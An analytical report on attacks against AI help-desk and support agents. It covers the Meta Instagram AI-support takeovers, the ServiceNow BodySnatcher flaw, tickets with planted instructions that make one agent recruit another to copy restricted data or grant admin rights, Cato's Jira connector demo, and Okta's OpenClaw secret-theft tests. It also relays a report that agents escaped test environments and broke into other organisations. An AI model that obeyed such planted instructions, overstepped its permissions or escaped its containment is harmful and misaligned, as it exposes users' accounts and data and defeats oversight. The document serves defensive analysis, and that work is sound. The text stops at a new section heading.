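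A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Help desk agents also spend much of their time processing material in which attacks can be hidden. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05 per cent of the time against direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of the time against attacks hidden in such material.

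Better resistance to injection also doesn't necessarily mean better resistance to false claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes the model as the company's most robust so far on a test of indirect injection. It also reports that the model accepts claims of authorization it cannot verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did. He and colleagues found that adding injected orders to social pressure made GPT-6 easier to fool but Opus 4.6 harder to fool, which suggests that resistance to one kind of attack doesn't guarantee resistance to the other.

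Better models could still help a great deal by checking more claims. In the same experiments, every model verified less than a third of the suspicious claims it met. A model that reliably looked up the approval record, or asked the manager through a known channel, would avoid the problem of the copied message because it would no longer rely on the message alone. OpenAI expects a maximally intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person, but adds that using one will not always be feasible or affordable. The company still has to provide the record and the channel, and it needs a gateway for the times when the model doesn't use them.

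### Are clerks any safer?

Neither a human help desk clerk nor an AI agent is certain to resist manipulation, as Clorox and Co-op found with human clerks. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved" (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder called that comparison misleading.

Neither a clerk listening to a well-prepared impostor nor a model reading a copied message can tell from the words alone whether the request is authorised. This is a reason not to rely on the judgement of either. A clerk can choose to check outside the conversation, by ringing the manager or walking over to someone's desk, but an agent can do this only if the company has given it a way to.

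If an AI agent and a human clerk each accept 2 per cent of false stories, the agent is more dangerous when an attacker can rehearse against it in private and then use the same story at hundreds of companies. A company that replaces its clerks with an agent equally good at detecting false stories, and gives it the same freedom to act, therefore increases its risk. If the company also puts the agent behind a gateway that requires proof of identity and approval, it may well end up safer than it was with clerks who could skip both.

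## Incidents in deployed AI support systems

In spring 2026, attackers took over thousands of Instagram accounts by asking an AI support tool for help with accounts that weren't theirs. Meta, which owns Instagram, discovered the problem on May 31 and reported it by letter to the attorneys general of several US states within a week. The letters give the company's own explanation of the fault, but one of its lawyers signed them, and Meta had good reason to word them carefully.

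### What the attackers asked for

In March, Meta announced that it was extending AI support to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the company said the assistant would be able to reset passwords and advertised "Solutions, not just suggestions". Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, describes the tool, High Touch Support, as an AI-assisted system for people locked out of their accounts. Users could ask it to send a password reset link to their email address.

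Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which the attackers demonstrated their method. They used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account owner's home, started a password reset, and chose to chat with the assistant. They then asked it to link the account to a new email address they controlled. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and the code let them set a new password.

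The request that 404 Media quoted is a few short, polite sentences. The writer's only deception is to imply that the account is theirs. They don't claim any rank, invent an emergency or provide stolen personal details. These attackers needed little more than a username and a rough idea of where the owner lived, whereas the Co-op attackers had to answer security questions.

The false location may also have made the takeover harder for the AI to detect. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre quotes Meta's March announcement, in which the company promised that the AI could prevent takeovers by noticing a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Meta pointed out that each of these changes might look harmless to a human reviewer. If an attacker appears to be in the owner's home town, the login doesn't seem to come from a new place.

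Many of the attackers wanted short usernames from Instagram's early days, which sell for thousands of dollars. The hackers claimed to have taken names worth more than half a million dollars in total. Others wanted publicity. Over the last weekend of May, pro-Iranian images and messages appeared on the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant and on the dormant account of the Obama White House. The White House hack has become the best-known example, but Meta disputes that it belongs with the others. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta accepts the account was hacked but disputes that it was done through its chatbot.

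### How many accounts, and for how long

Meta's entry in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists a total of 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. According to the Nebraska letter, Meta counted users who had no two-factor authentication (a form of MFA), whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, and whose accounts an unauthorized person had probably entered. Meta calls the total an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the real owners. Some coverage instead presented the figure as a minimum, such as this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), which gives the number of people notified as "at least 20,225".

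Internal Meta documents that The New York Times obtained give a larger number, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, according to The Star's *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (2026), which carries the Times story. The attackers breached 20,000 of them and changed the usernames of more than 3,500. The two totals are compatible if 34,000 counts the accounts whose passwords the attackers reset, as the headline of GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* suggests. In that case, the attackers reset about 14,000 passwords without getting into the accounts, presumably in many cases because a second factor stopped them.

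The starting date is less certain. Meta gave Maine a date of April 17, but according to GigaLaw's summary of the Times report, a group of hackers discovered the bug in March. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) also relays 404 Media's finding, based on Telegram messages, that the weakness had existed for several months. Attackers may have known of the bug for weeks before they used it widely, or Meta may not have traced the earliest cases.

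Even by Meta's dates, the abuse went on for 44 days before the company discovered it. Co-op and M&S detected their intruders far sooner, though an intruder who explores a company's network leaves many traces, while each Instagram takeover would have looked much like an ordinary password reset. Meta could still have counted the reset links sent to addresses not on the account. By its own description of how the system should have worked, there should have been none. Krebs on Security reported that word of the method began to spread on several Telegram channels on May 31, the day Meta discovered the abuse, so publicity may have alerted Meta before its own monitoring did.

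Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human about the problem. If they had, they could have raised the alarm sooner. Human clerks might have become suspicious if they had received several calls from people who had lost access after resets they never requested.

### The second factor

According to Meta's letter, a new password was not enough to enter an account with two-factor authentication. The hackers who released the video also said that their method failed against such accounts. This agreement is fairly strong evidence because the two sides had little reason to help each other. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest option Instagram offers, would probably have blocked the attack.

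Some evidence suggests that two-factor authentication did not always protect accounts. Jane Manchun Wong, a security researcher who used to work at Meta, reported losing a secondary account that had it enabled, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. The thief may have used another method, since a four-letter username like Wong's attracts many thieves. Tangermann writes that the new email address let the attackers complete two-factor authentication, but this may confuse the one-time reset code, which went to the new address, with the separate code that an account with a second factor requires at login.

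Malwarebytes' *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026) reports that when an attempt triggered stronger checks, attackers apparently passed them with fake videos of the owner, made from pictures on Instagram. Malwarebytes, a security company, doesn't say how often this happened, and Meta's letter doesn't mention it. If the report is right, some of the takeovers had a cause other than the missing email check.

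### Meta's response and the reports of further takeovers

Meta told Nebraska that, on the day it identified the attack, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code from its live systems, and cancelled every reset link the fault had produced. It also required a security check on all potentially affected accounts and told their owners to set new passwords. According to Maine's listing, Meta notified the people affected on June 19, nearly three weeks after the discovery, though some users had received warnings in the first days of June.

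On Monday, June 1, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone announced that the company had fixed the issue. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, wrote that on Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked. Wong reported that the secondary account was lost and the primary account's password was changed again after Meta's announcement. Esther Crawford, a director of product management at Meta, also reported that a five-letter username was stolen.

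Android Authority reports a more specific accusation from users of one Telegram channel, who claimed that Meta had only removed the "Get Support" button and that the assistant still answered anyone who contacted it with a script. This would be a serious failure, because hiding a button doesn't change the software that resets passwords. But people on these channels were selling stolen usernames, and sellers benefit if buyers expect the supply to continue. The claim also contradicts Meta's later statement to a state authority that it had removed the code itself. Some of the alarm may have come from the clean-up, since Stone warned that users might receive reset notices or face security questions. Owners may also have discovered older thefts only after the news broke. These explanations account for many of the reports, but not obviously Wong's. Meta has not published the times of the last fraudulent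 resets, which would settle the matter.

Meta promised to repair the check on email addresses before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. It is unclear whether the tool has returned. According to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026), which draws on the Times documents, Meta paused only the password recovery experiment and kept its wider programme of AI support. *Meta makes AI Developer Assistant its primary support option* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August Meta made an AI assistant the main source of help for outside software developers. That assistant answers technical questions, which requires much less authority than resetting a password.

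The legal consequences are also unsettled. In June the website ClassActionU invited affected users to come forward for a possible class action. Such invitations often lead to a lawsuit, but not always. An earlier *Class Action Complaint* (2024) against Meta predates both this incident and the AI tool. Its plaintiffs accuse Meta of abandoning users who lost their accounts to hackers, after mass layoffs in late 2022 and early 2023 gutted its support team. The complaint describes a shortage of human help that such a tool might relieve.

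### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Most reporters described a chatbot that hackers had fooled. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion. Meta gave a different explanation in its letter, saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", but that a bug in a separate code path kept the system from checking whether the email address in the request matched the one on the account. The system therefore sent the link to the stranger's address when it should have rejected the request.

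The broken check is enough to explain the takeovers, even if the model was not unusually easy to persuade. Had the check worked, the software would have refused every request with an unfamiliar address, and the attack as Meta describes it would have failed even with the same model. A model that was harder to persuade would have stopped some attackers, but with the check still broken, others would have found a better story. The simplicity of the request also fits this explanation, since attackers usually need more than a polite sentence or two to overcome a model's resistance.

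Willison (2026) reached a similar view on the day the story broke. He thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection and blamed Meta for giving a support bot the power to skip the entire recovery process. Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, in a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, called it "a foundational architecture failure" because the model could take privileged actions without matching access controls. Like Meta, both place the fault in the system around the model, but they consider it a design failure, while Meta treats it as an isolated bug.

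How far Meta's explanation excuses the assistant depends on how the company meant it to work. If the assistant was supposed to accept any address the user typed and pass it to other software for checking, it broke no rule and was not tricked. But that design relied on a single check to keep strangers out of every account without a second factor, and Meta apparently did not notice that the check was missing. If the assistant's instructions told it to confirm ownership first, attackers did get it to break a rule, and the bug in the other code then allowed them to take over accounts. Meta has not published the instructions, and the attackers' videos show only the chat, so the public evidence doesn't show which design Meta intended.

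Both descriptions can be true. The assistant accepted a false claim of ownership, which is deception in the ordinary sense, and the software behind it then carried out a password reset it should have refused. Malwarebytes calls the assistant a confused deputy, and the term fits if it is applied to the whole system. The stranger chose the address and Meta's software had the power to reset the account's password, but no part of the system checked whether the stranger was entitled to reset it.

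Sources also disagree about what the system did with the new address. Meta says the system sent a reset link to an address that was not associated with the account. Malwarebytes and The Next Web say the assistant first changed or added the address on the account. The videos are consistent with both descriptions, because in either case the attacker would ask for a link to a new address and then receive a message there.

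### What each explanation implies for the remedy

A company could replace its chatbot's model, test it against a thousand deceptive conversations, and still have software that sends reset links to any address it receives. Malwarebytes leans toward treating the problem as one of training when it writes that Meta connected the assistant to its account systems "without being taught how to verify" that it was talking to the real owner. Better training might have made the assistant ask more questions, but a stranger can answer questions in a chat too.

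Meta's explanation suggests a simpler and more reliable fix, which is to compare the two addresses in ordinary code before any reset begins. The result doesn't depend on how persuasive the request is. But if the assistant can also add an address to an account, that action needs a check too, because an attacker could add an address first and then request the reset, and the two addresses would match. Meta's promise to check addresses against "existing account information" would prevent this only if an address added minutes earlier doesn't count as existing.

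The repair also makes recovery harder for honest users who have lost access to both their mailbox and their password, because they can't open a link sent to the old address. The security blog Cybersecguru, which Krebs on Security quotes, lists relinking a lost email address among the common tasks that Meta wanted the assistant to handle, and says that recovering a locked account through Instagram's older ticketing system could take weeks. Under a strict match, these users must return to that slow process unless Meta gives them a stronger way to prove ownership, such as a recovery method they registered beforehand.

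Westnedge's and Willison's criticisms suggest a broader remedy, which is to limit what one conversation can do. Later changes can introduce faults into correct code, and a system that relies on a single comparison has no protection when that comparison fails. With an independent second barrier, the same bug would have led to failed attempts instead of thousands of takeovers. Two-factor authentication provided that barrier, but only for users who had turned it on.

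The dispute also affects testing. To find this fault, testers have to try to recover an account that isn't theirs and check where the reset link arrives. Reading the assistant's transcripts might not reveal it, because they show a polite user asking for help and receiving it. Testers also have to repeat the test whenever anyone changes the assistant, the reset software or the connection between them.

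The Clorox calls suggest that human support agents also sometimes fail to verify callers, although The Next Web argues that a human would have done so before changing an address. The bigger difference between human agents and the Instagram tool is scale. The tool made the same mistake for everyone who asked, at any hour, and one video could teach the method to all its viewers.

### From a consumer desk to a company's own

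High Touch Support was a consumer support desk, open to anyone who could start an Instagram recovery, so the incident offers limited lessons for a company's internal help desk. Meta knows many of its users only by an email address, a phone number and what they post. An employer has personnel records for its staff, issued many of their devices, and can ask a manager or colleague to confirm their identity. It therefore has much better ways to check who a locked-out person is, and can more easily insist on a visit in person. Its help desk also serves thousands of people rather than the whole public, and may refuse to talk to anyone who is not already on the company's network.

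The figure of 20,225 accounts doesn't apply to a single company either. A company may have fewer staff accounts to lose, but losing one could do far more harm than losing an Instagram account. An Instagram password gives access to one person's messages and linked services, whereas the Clorox attackers gained privileged access to the network through two employees' accounts.

Both kinds of desk should send a reset link only to an address recorded before the request, and nothing said in the conversation should be able to change that address. The same rule applies to an AI help desk agent that emails a link, texts a code or, like ServiceNow's voice agent, can read a link aloud. Counting the links sent to unfamiliar addresses would be just as useful inside a company, and easier to act on, because a clerk could call each employee involved.

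A second factor protected many Instagram users because, according to Meta's letter, the tool reset passwords but not second factors. This protection applies only partly to internal help desks, which often reset both, as Clorox's did. If a company lets one agent reset both in a single conversation, its staff lose it.

The incident also did not involve most of a help desk's work. Nobody forged a manager's approval, planted a comment on a ticket or chose a friendly approver, because an Instagram reset requires no approval. The incident is therefore evidence about authentication, but not about how often a deployed agent would accept a false claim that somebody else had authorized a request. Malwarebytes mentions a report, again from Cybersecguru, of a later method that used hidden characters to manipulate the assistant. That would be prompt injection in the strict sense, but the only source is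 a single blog, and Meta's account of the takeovers describes nothing similar.

### How often it happens

Goldin expected "a lot more of these kinds of attacks", and surveys by software companies might seem to support this. In ServiceNow's October 2026 poll of cybersecurity leaders, 88 per cent of British firms had experienced an incident related to AI agents in the past year, and only 36 per cent said they could contain one in under 24 hours (Kelly, *88% of UK firms have had an "agentic security incident"*, 2026). In the German results, 92 per cent of firms had had an incident, and 28 per cent of those had contained it within a day (IT Finanzmagazin, *ServiceNow-Studie warnt vor Sicherheitsrisiken durch unkontrollierte KI-Agenten*, 2026).

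These percentages are given without the number of firms polled or a definition of "agentic security incident", and the definition matters more. The term would presumably cover an attacker talking an agent into resetting a password, but it might also cover an agent deleting the wrong file or showing an employee a document it should have withheld, with no attacker involved. ServiceNow's security chief, Ben de Bont, described the year's headline incidents as a warning. Kelly's report gave as examples agents that escaped from test environments at OpenAI and then broke into other organisations, and similar cases at Anthropic and Meta. These incidents were serious, but none involved deceiving a help desk.

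The percentages also count firms, each of which may run many agents. Of the German firms in the poll, 54 per cent use between 100 and 999 agents, and 29 per cent use more than 1,000. If a firm runs 100 agents and each independently has a 2.5 per cent chance of an incident in a year, the chance of at least one incident is 1 − 0.975^100, or about 92 per cent. For a firm with 1,000 agents, a 0.25 per cent chance per agent gives about the same result. The real risks are neither equal nor independent, but the example shows that about 90 per cent of firms could have an incident even if individual agents rarely go wrong. Many firms may not know how many agents they run, because only 59 per cent of the German security teams had a complete and current list of the agents in use.

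ServiceNow has a commercial interest in the poll's result because it sells both AI agents and the software to control them. Moore (2026), in *'We have a kill switch that stops AI agents that go rogue'*, reports that ServiceNow's chief executive, Bill McDermott, promised to lead companies "from AI chaos to AI discipline". McDermott told Computer Weekly that without governance "the whole company can come down". A frightening number helps to sell the control software. The poll could still be accurate, but this interest is a reason to check its questions and sample before relying on it.

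Another vendor's survey gives a much lower figure. DIGIT's *Half of Firms Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) covers research by the software company Gravitee that appeared less than three weeks after Kelly's article. The two companies probably surveyed different people or defined an incident differently, since the danger can hardly have fallen by almost half in that time.

To estimate how often attacks on help desk agents succeed, a company would have to count the fraudulent requests its agent received and those it granted, including frauds that nobody noticed at the time. In the Instagram case, Meta has reported how many accounts the attackers may have entered, but not how many they tried or how many honest users the tool helped over the same 44 days.

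## Flaws reported by security researchers and company testers

Security firms and vendors also attack AI support systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Their reports from 2025 and 2026 describe three kinds of failure: systems that accepted a false identity, agents that had permissions their tasks didn't require, and models that treated the text of a ticket as an instruction.

### BodySnatcher: an email address as proof of identity

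In October 2025 Aaron Costello, then head of security research at the software security company AppOmni, told ServiceNow that a stranger could give orders to its AI agents by posing as an administrator. AppOmni called the flaw BodySnatcher, and it is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws.

The flaw was in the link between ServiceNow and outside chat programs. Many companies let staff use Virtual Agent, ServiceNow's chatbot, from Slack or Microsoft Teams. ServiceNow has to verify that each message came through an approved program and identify the employee who wrote it. AppOmni explains that the program can identify itself with a secret, which works like a password. A feature called auto-linking then matches the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account.

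ServiceNow later added connections that let outside AI agents communicate with its own. These came with the same unchanging secret for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any company where the connections were active. Auto-linking, which matched the person in the chat to a ServiceNow account, required only an email address. A stranger with the secret and an administrator's email address could therefore continue the conversation as that administrator, without a password or a second factor.

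### What the agent added to the flaw

AppOmni judged that these two faults alone carried a "relatively minimal" risk. Virtual Agent follows paths that developers set in advance, so an attacker who impersonated an administrator could not do everything an administrator could. The worst use Costello found was to send a message to a human clerk in a trusted person's name, such as a request for an account for a contractor. Even this had limited value because the attacker could not see the clerk's replies, which went to an address the attacker didn't control.

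AI agents made the same faults far more dangerous. Costello found an internal workflow that would start any active agent for a user with the right permissions, even if the company had not made that agent available in a chat. The Record Management AI agent, an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software, could create records in any table, including records for user accounts and their roles. In Costello's demonstration, the agent created a new user and gave it the administrator role. Costello then set a password through the ordinary "Forgot Password?" page and logged in.

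Costello couldn't see the agent's replies, and so had no way to get the new user's internal ID, which was needed to assign the role. Costello put both tasks into one request, and the agent carried the ID from the first to the second. Because the tool was in supervised mode, the agent stopped before each change to ask for confirmation, but this safeguard failed because it asked the impostor. Costello couldn't see the question, but waited a few seconds and sent an approval anyway.

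The attack required no clever pretext, only a plain order that a real administrator would have been entitled to give. A model that obeyed administrators perfectly would have carried it out. As in the Instagram takeovers, the identity check had already failed by the time the model evaluated the request.

The rule that password reset links should go only to an address already on file protects existing accounts. But the final reset was for an account the agent had created on the attacker's orders, with an email address the attacker chose, so a reset could follow the rule and still let the attacker in.

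### The patch and the search for abuse

On October 30, a week after Costello's report, ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts. It replaced the shared credentials and removed the Record Management agent. Customers who run the software on their own servers had to install an update. The CVE record, which MITRE (2026) published on January 12, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. In that record, ServiceNow states that an unauthenticated user could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. AppOmni goes further and calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far.

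Costello told TechInformed that all customers were at risk because ServiceNow gave the agent to everyone by default. AppOmni's technical account supports a somewhat narrower claim, since the attack required both the AI agents application and an active connection of the faulty type.

TechRadar's *ServiceNow patches critical security flaw which could allow user impersonation* reported no known exploitation when the flaw became public. CISA's entry in the CVE record, dated two days after publication, also lists exploitation as "none". This is only mildly reassuring about the months before the patch, because abuse would have been hard to detect. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether an impostor started a conversation. An investigator would have to notice other signs, such as an administrator connecting from an unfamiliar network address or a new account with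 an outside email address.

AppOmni warns that customers can recreate the same weakness in their own connections and agents. It recommends requiring a second factor for auto-linking, which would have stopped BodySnatcher at the impersonation stage. The script that links the accounts must also contain the code that performs this check. Otherwise, an administrator could see the second factor listed as required on a connection that never checks it. AppOmni also advises companies to switch off agents they no longer use, since an attacker could start one the company had forgotten.

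### An HR agent that could change salaries

Even a sound identity check doesn't help when an employee who has logged in properly asks for something they have no right to. ServiceNow met this problem in 2025, when its own security team talked an AI agent that handled routine HR requests into changing employees' salaries. *ServiceNow Limits AI Agent Access After Salary Glitch* (Cross, 2026) reports that Pat Casey, the company's chief technology officer, disclosed the test in an interview with Analytics India Magazine. Cross writes for Auton AI News, a small site, so the details are second-hand.

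The agent had access to a function that could write to the pay database. It was not supposed to use that function, but nothing stopped it once the testers found the right prompt. In one place Cross describes the agent as having read access to salaries and being manipulated into writing them, but persuading an agent cannot give it new permissions. With read access alone, the agent might have agreed to a raise, but the database would have rejected the change.

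Cross does not explain whose permissions the agent used. If it used the caller's, it should have been able to change pay only when the caller was already allowed to. Any employee who persuaded the agent could have changed pay if it had its own account.

The article's headline implies that ServiceNow cut the agent's access, but the text doesn't describe the fix and gives only Casey's general advice. Casey recommends that companies give an agent only the functions its task needs and have a person approve changes to sensitive records before they happen. Casey also wants companies to treat a change to an agent's prompt, model or tools like a change to production software, and to test it against attacks before release. It is unclear whether the testers altered real pay records or copies, or how many attempts they needed.

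Excessive permissions may well be common, though the evidence is anecdotal. Eric Woodruff, chief identity architect at the security company Semperis, told TechInformed of many cases in which business teams buy an AI system, "just point it at everything" and discover afterwards how loosely they had restricted access to their data.

### Okta's tests of OpenClaw

In *Phishing the agent*, Kirk and Daly (2026), two employees of the login company Okta, examined what happens when an agent can reach nearly everything on its owner's computer. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model read files, browse the web and, if the owner allows it, run commands. Owners often control it from their phones through the messaging service Telegram. OpenClaw is a personal assistant, not a help desk product, but some of the tests are closely relevant to help desks.

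In one test, Kirk and Daly told an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to act as an IT help desk administrator. The agent retrieved a Wi-Fi password from Keychain, the Mac's password store, and sent it to the attacker through Telegram. It could read the password because the computer's user had earlier chosen "always allow" for certain items, not because the prompt gave it an administrator's job title.

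Another test began with the attacker already in control of the owner's Telegram account and trying to steal an OAuth token, a stored key that lets software use an account without its password. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model behind this agent, tends to resist sending such secrets. The attacker split the theft into steps that each looked acceptable and restarted the agent partway through, so that it no longer remembered having displayed the token. The agent then sent the attacker an image containing the token. An IT help desk agent that keeps no memory of earlier conversations could have the same weakness, because no single conversation would contain the whole theft.

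Secrets also leaked without any attacker. Kirk and Daly asked an agent to fill in an enquiry form on a mock website for a pie business, and it put its entire store of passwords and keys into the email address box. The agent ran on a small model whose makers designed it to work without the usual safety restrictions, so the result is weak evidence about the models that large vendors use.

Other results were mixed. One agent refused to write code that would have exposed credentials. Another became so cautious that it refused to answer a basic question about where the computer stored a token, but it answered when reminded that the information was public. A third sent its user a token over Telegram, then immediately advised the user to revoke it because sending it that way was unsafe. The warning was correct, but an attacker reading the chat would already have had the token.

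Kirk and Daly credit OpenClaw's developers with fixing bugs quickly and adding security options since the launch, but report no response to these tests. They tested what an attacker could do after taking over the Telegram account, but not how the takeover might happen. A company whose help desk agent accepts requests from Slack or Teams faces a similar risk if it treats control of a chat account as sufficient proof of identity.

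### Tickets that recruit a stronger agent

An attacker who cannot impersonate anyone or talk to a powerful agent may still be able to open a ticket. In research that AppOmni published in November 2025, before BodySnatcher, Costello tested whether the text of a ticket could take control of ServiceNow's agents when someone else used them.

Costello made two ready-made agents available to an administrator only. One read tickets and sorted them into categories, and the other, the Record Management agent, could read, create and change records. Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user's ticket contained an instruction to copy the contents of a restricted ticket into it, using other agents if necessary.

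The administrator made a routine request for the first agent to handle the ticket. According to AppOmni, that agent followed the planted instruction and brought in the stronger agent, which copied the restricted text into the low-privileged user's own ticket, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. With more complex prompts, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, in a system that could send email, to send data out.

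Costello had allowed only the administrator to call the agents, but this did not stop the attack, because the attacker could wait for the administrator to call them. The agents then followed the attacker's instructions with the administrator's rights, although the attacker had almost none. This is nearly the original form of the confused deputy problem, and the NCSC's rule of lowering a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads would have prevented it.

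Three default settings allowed the first agent to find the second. The standard language models supported the search for other agents, agents in the same chat channel automatically formed a team, and each agent became visible to its team when someone published it. Costello adds that the attack works only if the tools run without confirmation. In the BodySnatcher demonstration, the Record Management agent's tool for creating records required confirmation, so the default settings may not always have been enough for the whole attack.

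ServiceNow replied that the system worked as intended, and the company updated its documentation to state the risks more clearly, according to The Hacker News (2025). TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that the company planned no other changes. Costello agreed that the behaviour "isn't a bug in the AI" and found it alarming for that reason.

Who has to act on a flaw depends on whether the vendor calls it a bug or a setting. ServiceNow fixed BodySnatcher for its hosted customers, who didn't have to do anything. But to prevent agents from recruiting one another, each customer has to learn of the risk, put the powerful tools into supervised mode and separate its agents into teams. ServiceNow removed the Record Management agent after BodySnatcher, so probably nobody can repeat the exact demonstration, but customers can build agents with similar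 powers.

### Tickets from outside the company

The planted text can also come from an outsider, because many service desks accept tickets from customers. In May 2025, Atlassian released a connector that lets AI models work with its products, including Jira Service Management. The connector uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking language models to data and tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* reported that researchers at the network security company Cato Networks demonstrated an attack through the connector in June.

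In a demonstration by Cato Networks (2025), an outsider submits a support ticket containing an instruction for the AI. When an employee later uses an AI function connected to the ticket system, the model reads the ticket and follows the instruction with the employee's privileges, either altering internal data or writing it into the outsider's ticket. Cato Networks describes the employee as the attacker's proxy, since the outsider never logs in as an employee.

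An attacker can use the same ticket to send instructions to the agent and to receive stolen data in its reply, without any connection to a suspicious website. Blocking either step would stop the service desk from working, because it has to read what customers write and reply to them. Willison (2025) considered the attack a new case of what he calls the "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. A customer service desk with an AI agent easily meets all three conditions.

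In a general note to customers about MCP, Atlassian lists prompt injection among the risks and warns that models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". *Living Off AI*, an entry in PromptRiskDB, a database of attacks on AI systems, classes the Cato demonstration as an exercise and links no CVE number to it. A count of CVE records would therefore include BodySnatcher but miss this attack, because the weakness comes from the way companies combine models and tickets.

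A malicious ticket can compromise AI agents outside the help desk. On August 1, 2025, Marina Simakov of the security company Zenity Labs showed that a malicious Jira ticket could take control of Cursor, an AI tool for writing software. Snyk (2025), a company that sells security tools for developers, attributes the danger to untrusted text reaching an agent that can take actions and access secrets such as passwords. A company that carefully restricts its help desk agent might still be exposed when a programmer asks a different agent to work through the open tickets.

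### Where the failures overlap

Most of these attacks depended on more than one weakness, so sorting them by a single cause would hide part of what went wrong.

| Case | Where the attacker started | Identity | Permission | Text treated as an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BodySnatcher | A stranger with the shared secret and an email address | Failed | The agent could create any record | Not needed |
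| Salary test | ServiceNow's own testers | No failure reported | The agent could write to pay records | In the testers' prompts, with no ticket reported |
| Agents recruiting agents | A user who could only open tickets | Held | The agents had the administrator's rights | Yes, from a ticket |
| Cato Networks' demonstration | An outsider who could open a ticket | Held | The AI function had the employee's rights | Yes, from a ticket |
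| OpenClaw theft by Telegram | Someone in control of the owner's Telegram account | Failed by assumption | The agent could reach stored secrets | Not needed |

Permission played a part in every case, but this is partly because testers look for harmful results, which an agent can produce only if it has permission to take the harmful action. MITRE's record classifies even BodySnatcher as "execution with unnecessary privileges", although the accompanying description is about impersonation. The administrator's rights were not excessive for an administrator, but they became dangerous when a stranger could use them.

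A safeguard that stops one attack may not stop another. Costello recommends supervised mode against planted tickets, which makes sense because an honest administrator who had asked for one ticket to be sorted would see an unexpected request to copy a different one. Supervised mode would not protect against BodySnatcher, where the confirmation request went to the attacker. A model that ignored every instruction in a ticket would have defeated the recruiting attack and Cato Networks' demonstration, but it would still have obeyed the attacker posing as an administrator. A second authentication factor would have stopped that impostor, but not the user who opened a malicious ticket under their own name.

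A company can learn little from a vendor's general assurance that its agent is "secure" or that a human stays in control. The company needs to know who confirms an action and how the system verifies that person's identity.

### How far the evidence reaches

A successful demonstration proves that an attack is possible in the configuration the researcher used. BodySnatcher's identity fault was in ordinary code, which does the same thing every time, so the impersonation should have worked on any system with the same versions and settings. The agent's part of the attack was less certain, because a model may plan the same task differently on each run.

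Attacks that depend on a model's reaction to a text are harder to generalise from. Costello doesn't say how many wordings failed before one worked, and Kirk and Daly give no success rates. Even if Costello's ticket had worked on the first and only try, one success would not rule out a low success rate. A success that comes after a researcher has repeatedly rewritten the text is even weaker evidence of the rate.

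The demonstrations also don't show how many companies use a vulnerable configuration. AppOmni writes that nearly half of its customers in the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, use the two ServiceNow applications involved in BodySnatcher. That figure covers only AppOmni's own customers, and it counts every company with the software, whether or not a faulty connection is switched on. The severity score of 9.3 reflects how easy the attack is and how much damage it could do, not how often it happens, so a flaw can score highly without anyone having used it.

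Newer models resist injected instructions better, so the planted tickets of 2025 might fail more often today. But better models do not fix flaws such as a shared secret or an unnecessary permission. If anything, a more capable agent would carry out an impostor's orders more reliably.

Many of the researchers sell a defence against the attacks they describe. Costello's report on agent recruitment advertises AgentGuard, an AppOmni product that Costello built, and SecurityBrief cited the same research when it covered AppOmni's new security features. Cato Networks promotes its controls for AI tools. Kirk and Daly conclude that companies should manage agents as identities, a service Okta sells. ServiceNow benefits even from its embarrassing salary test, because Cross's article presents the company's AI Control Tower as a way to monitor agents.

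This interest probably affects which results the companies publish and how alarming they make them sound more than it affects the basic facts. ServiceNow had good reason to dispute BodySnatcher, but it issued a patch and publicly credited Costello. It also confirmed that its agents could recruit one another, and disagreed only about whether that was a fault. The findings of Cato Networks and Okta have no such confirmation from the other side. Willison's agreement supports Cato Networks' reasoning, but Willison did not report repeating the test. Kirk and Daly's account is somewhat more credible because it includes refusals, which a company that only wanted to frighten customers could have left out.

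## Experiments in which an attacker talks to the agent

A demonstration like BodySnatcher shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To estimate the success rate, experimenters run the same kind of attack hundreds of times in a simulated workplace. In most of these tests, another language model plays the attacker, talks to the agent over many turns, and adjusts its story to the replies.

### A simulated IT support desk

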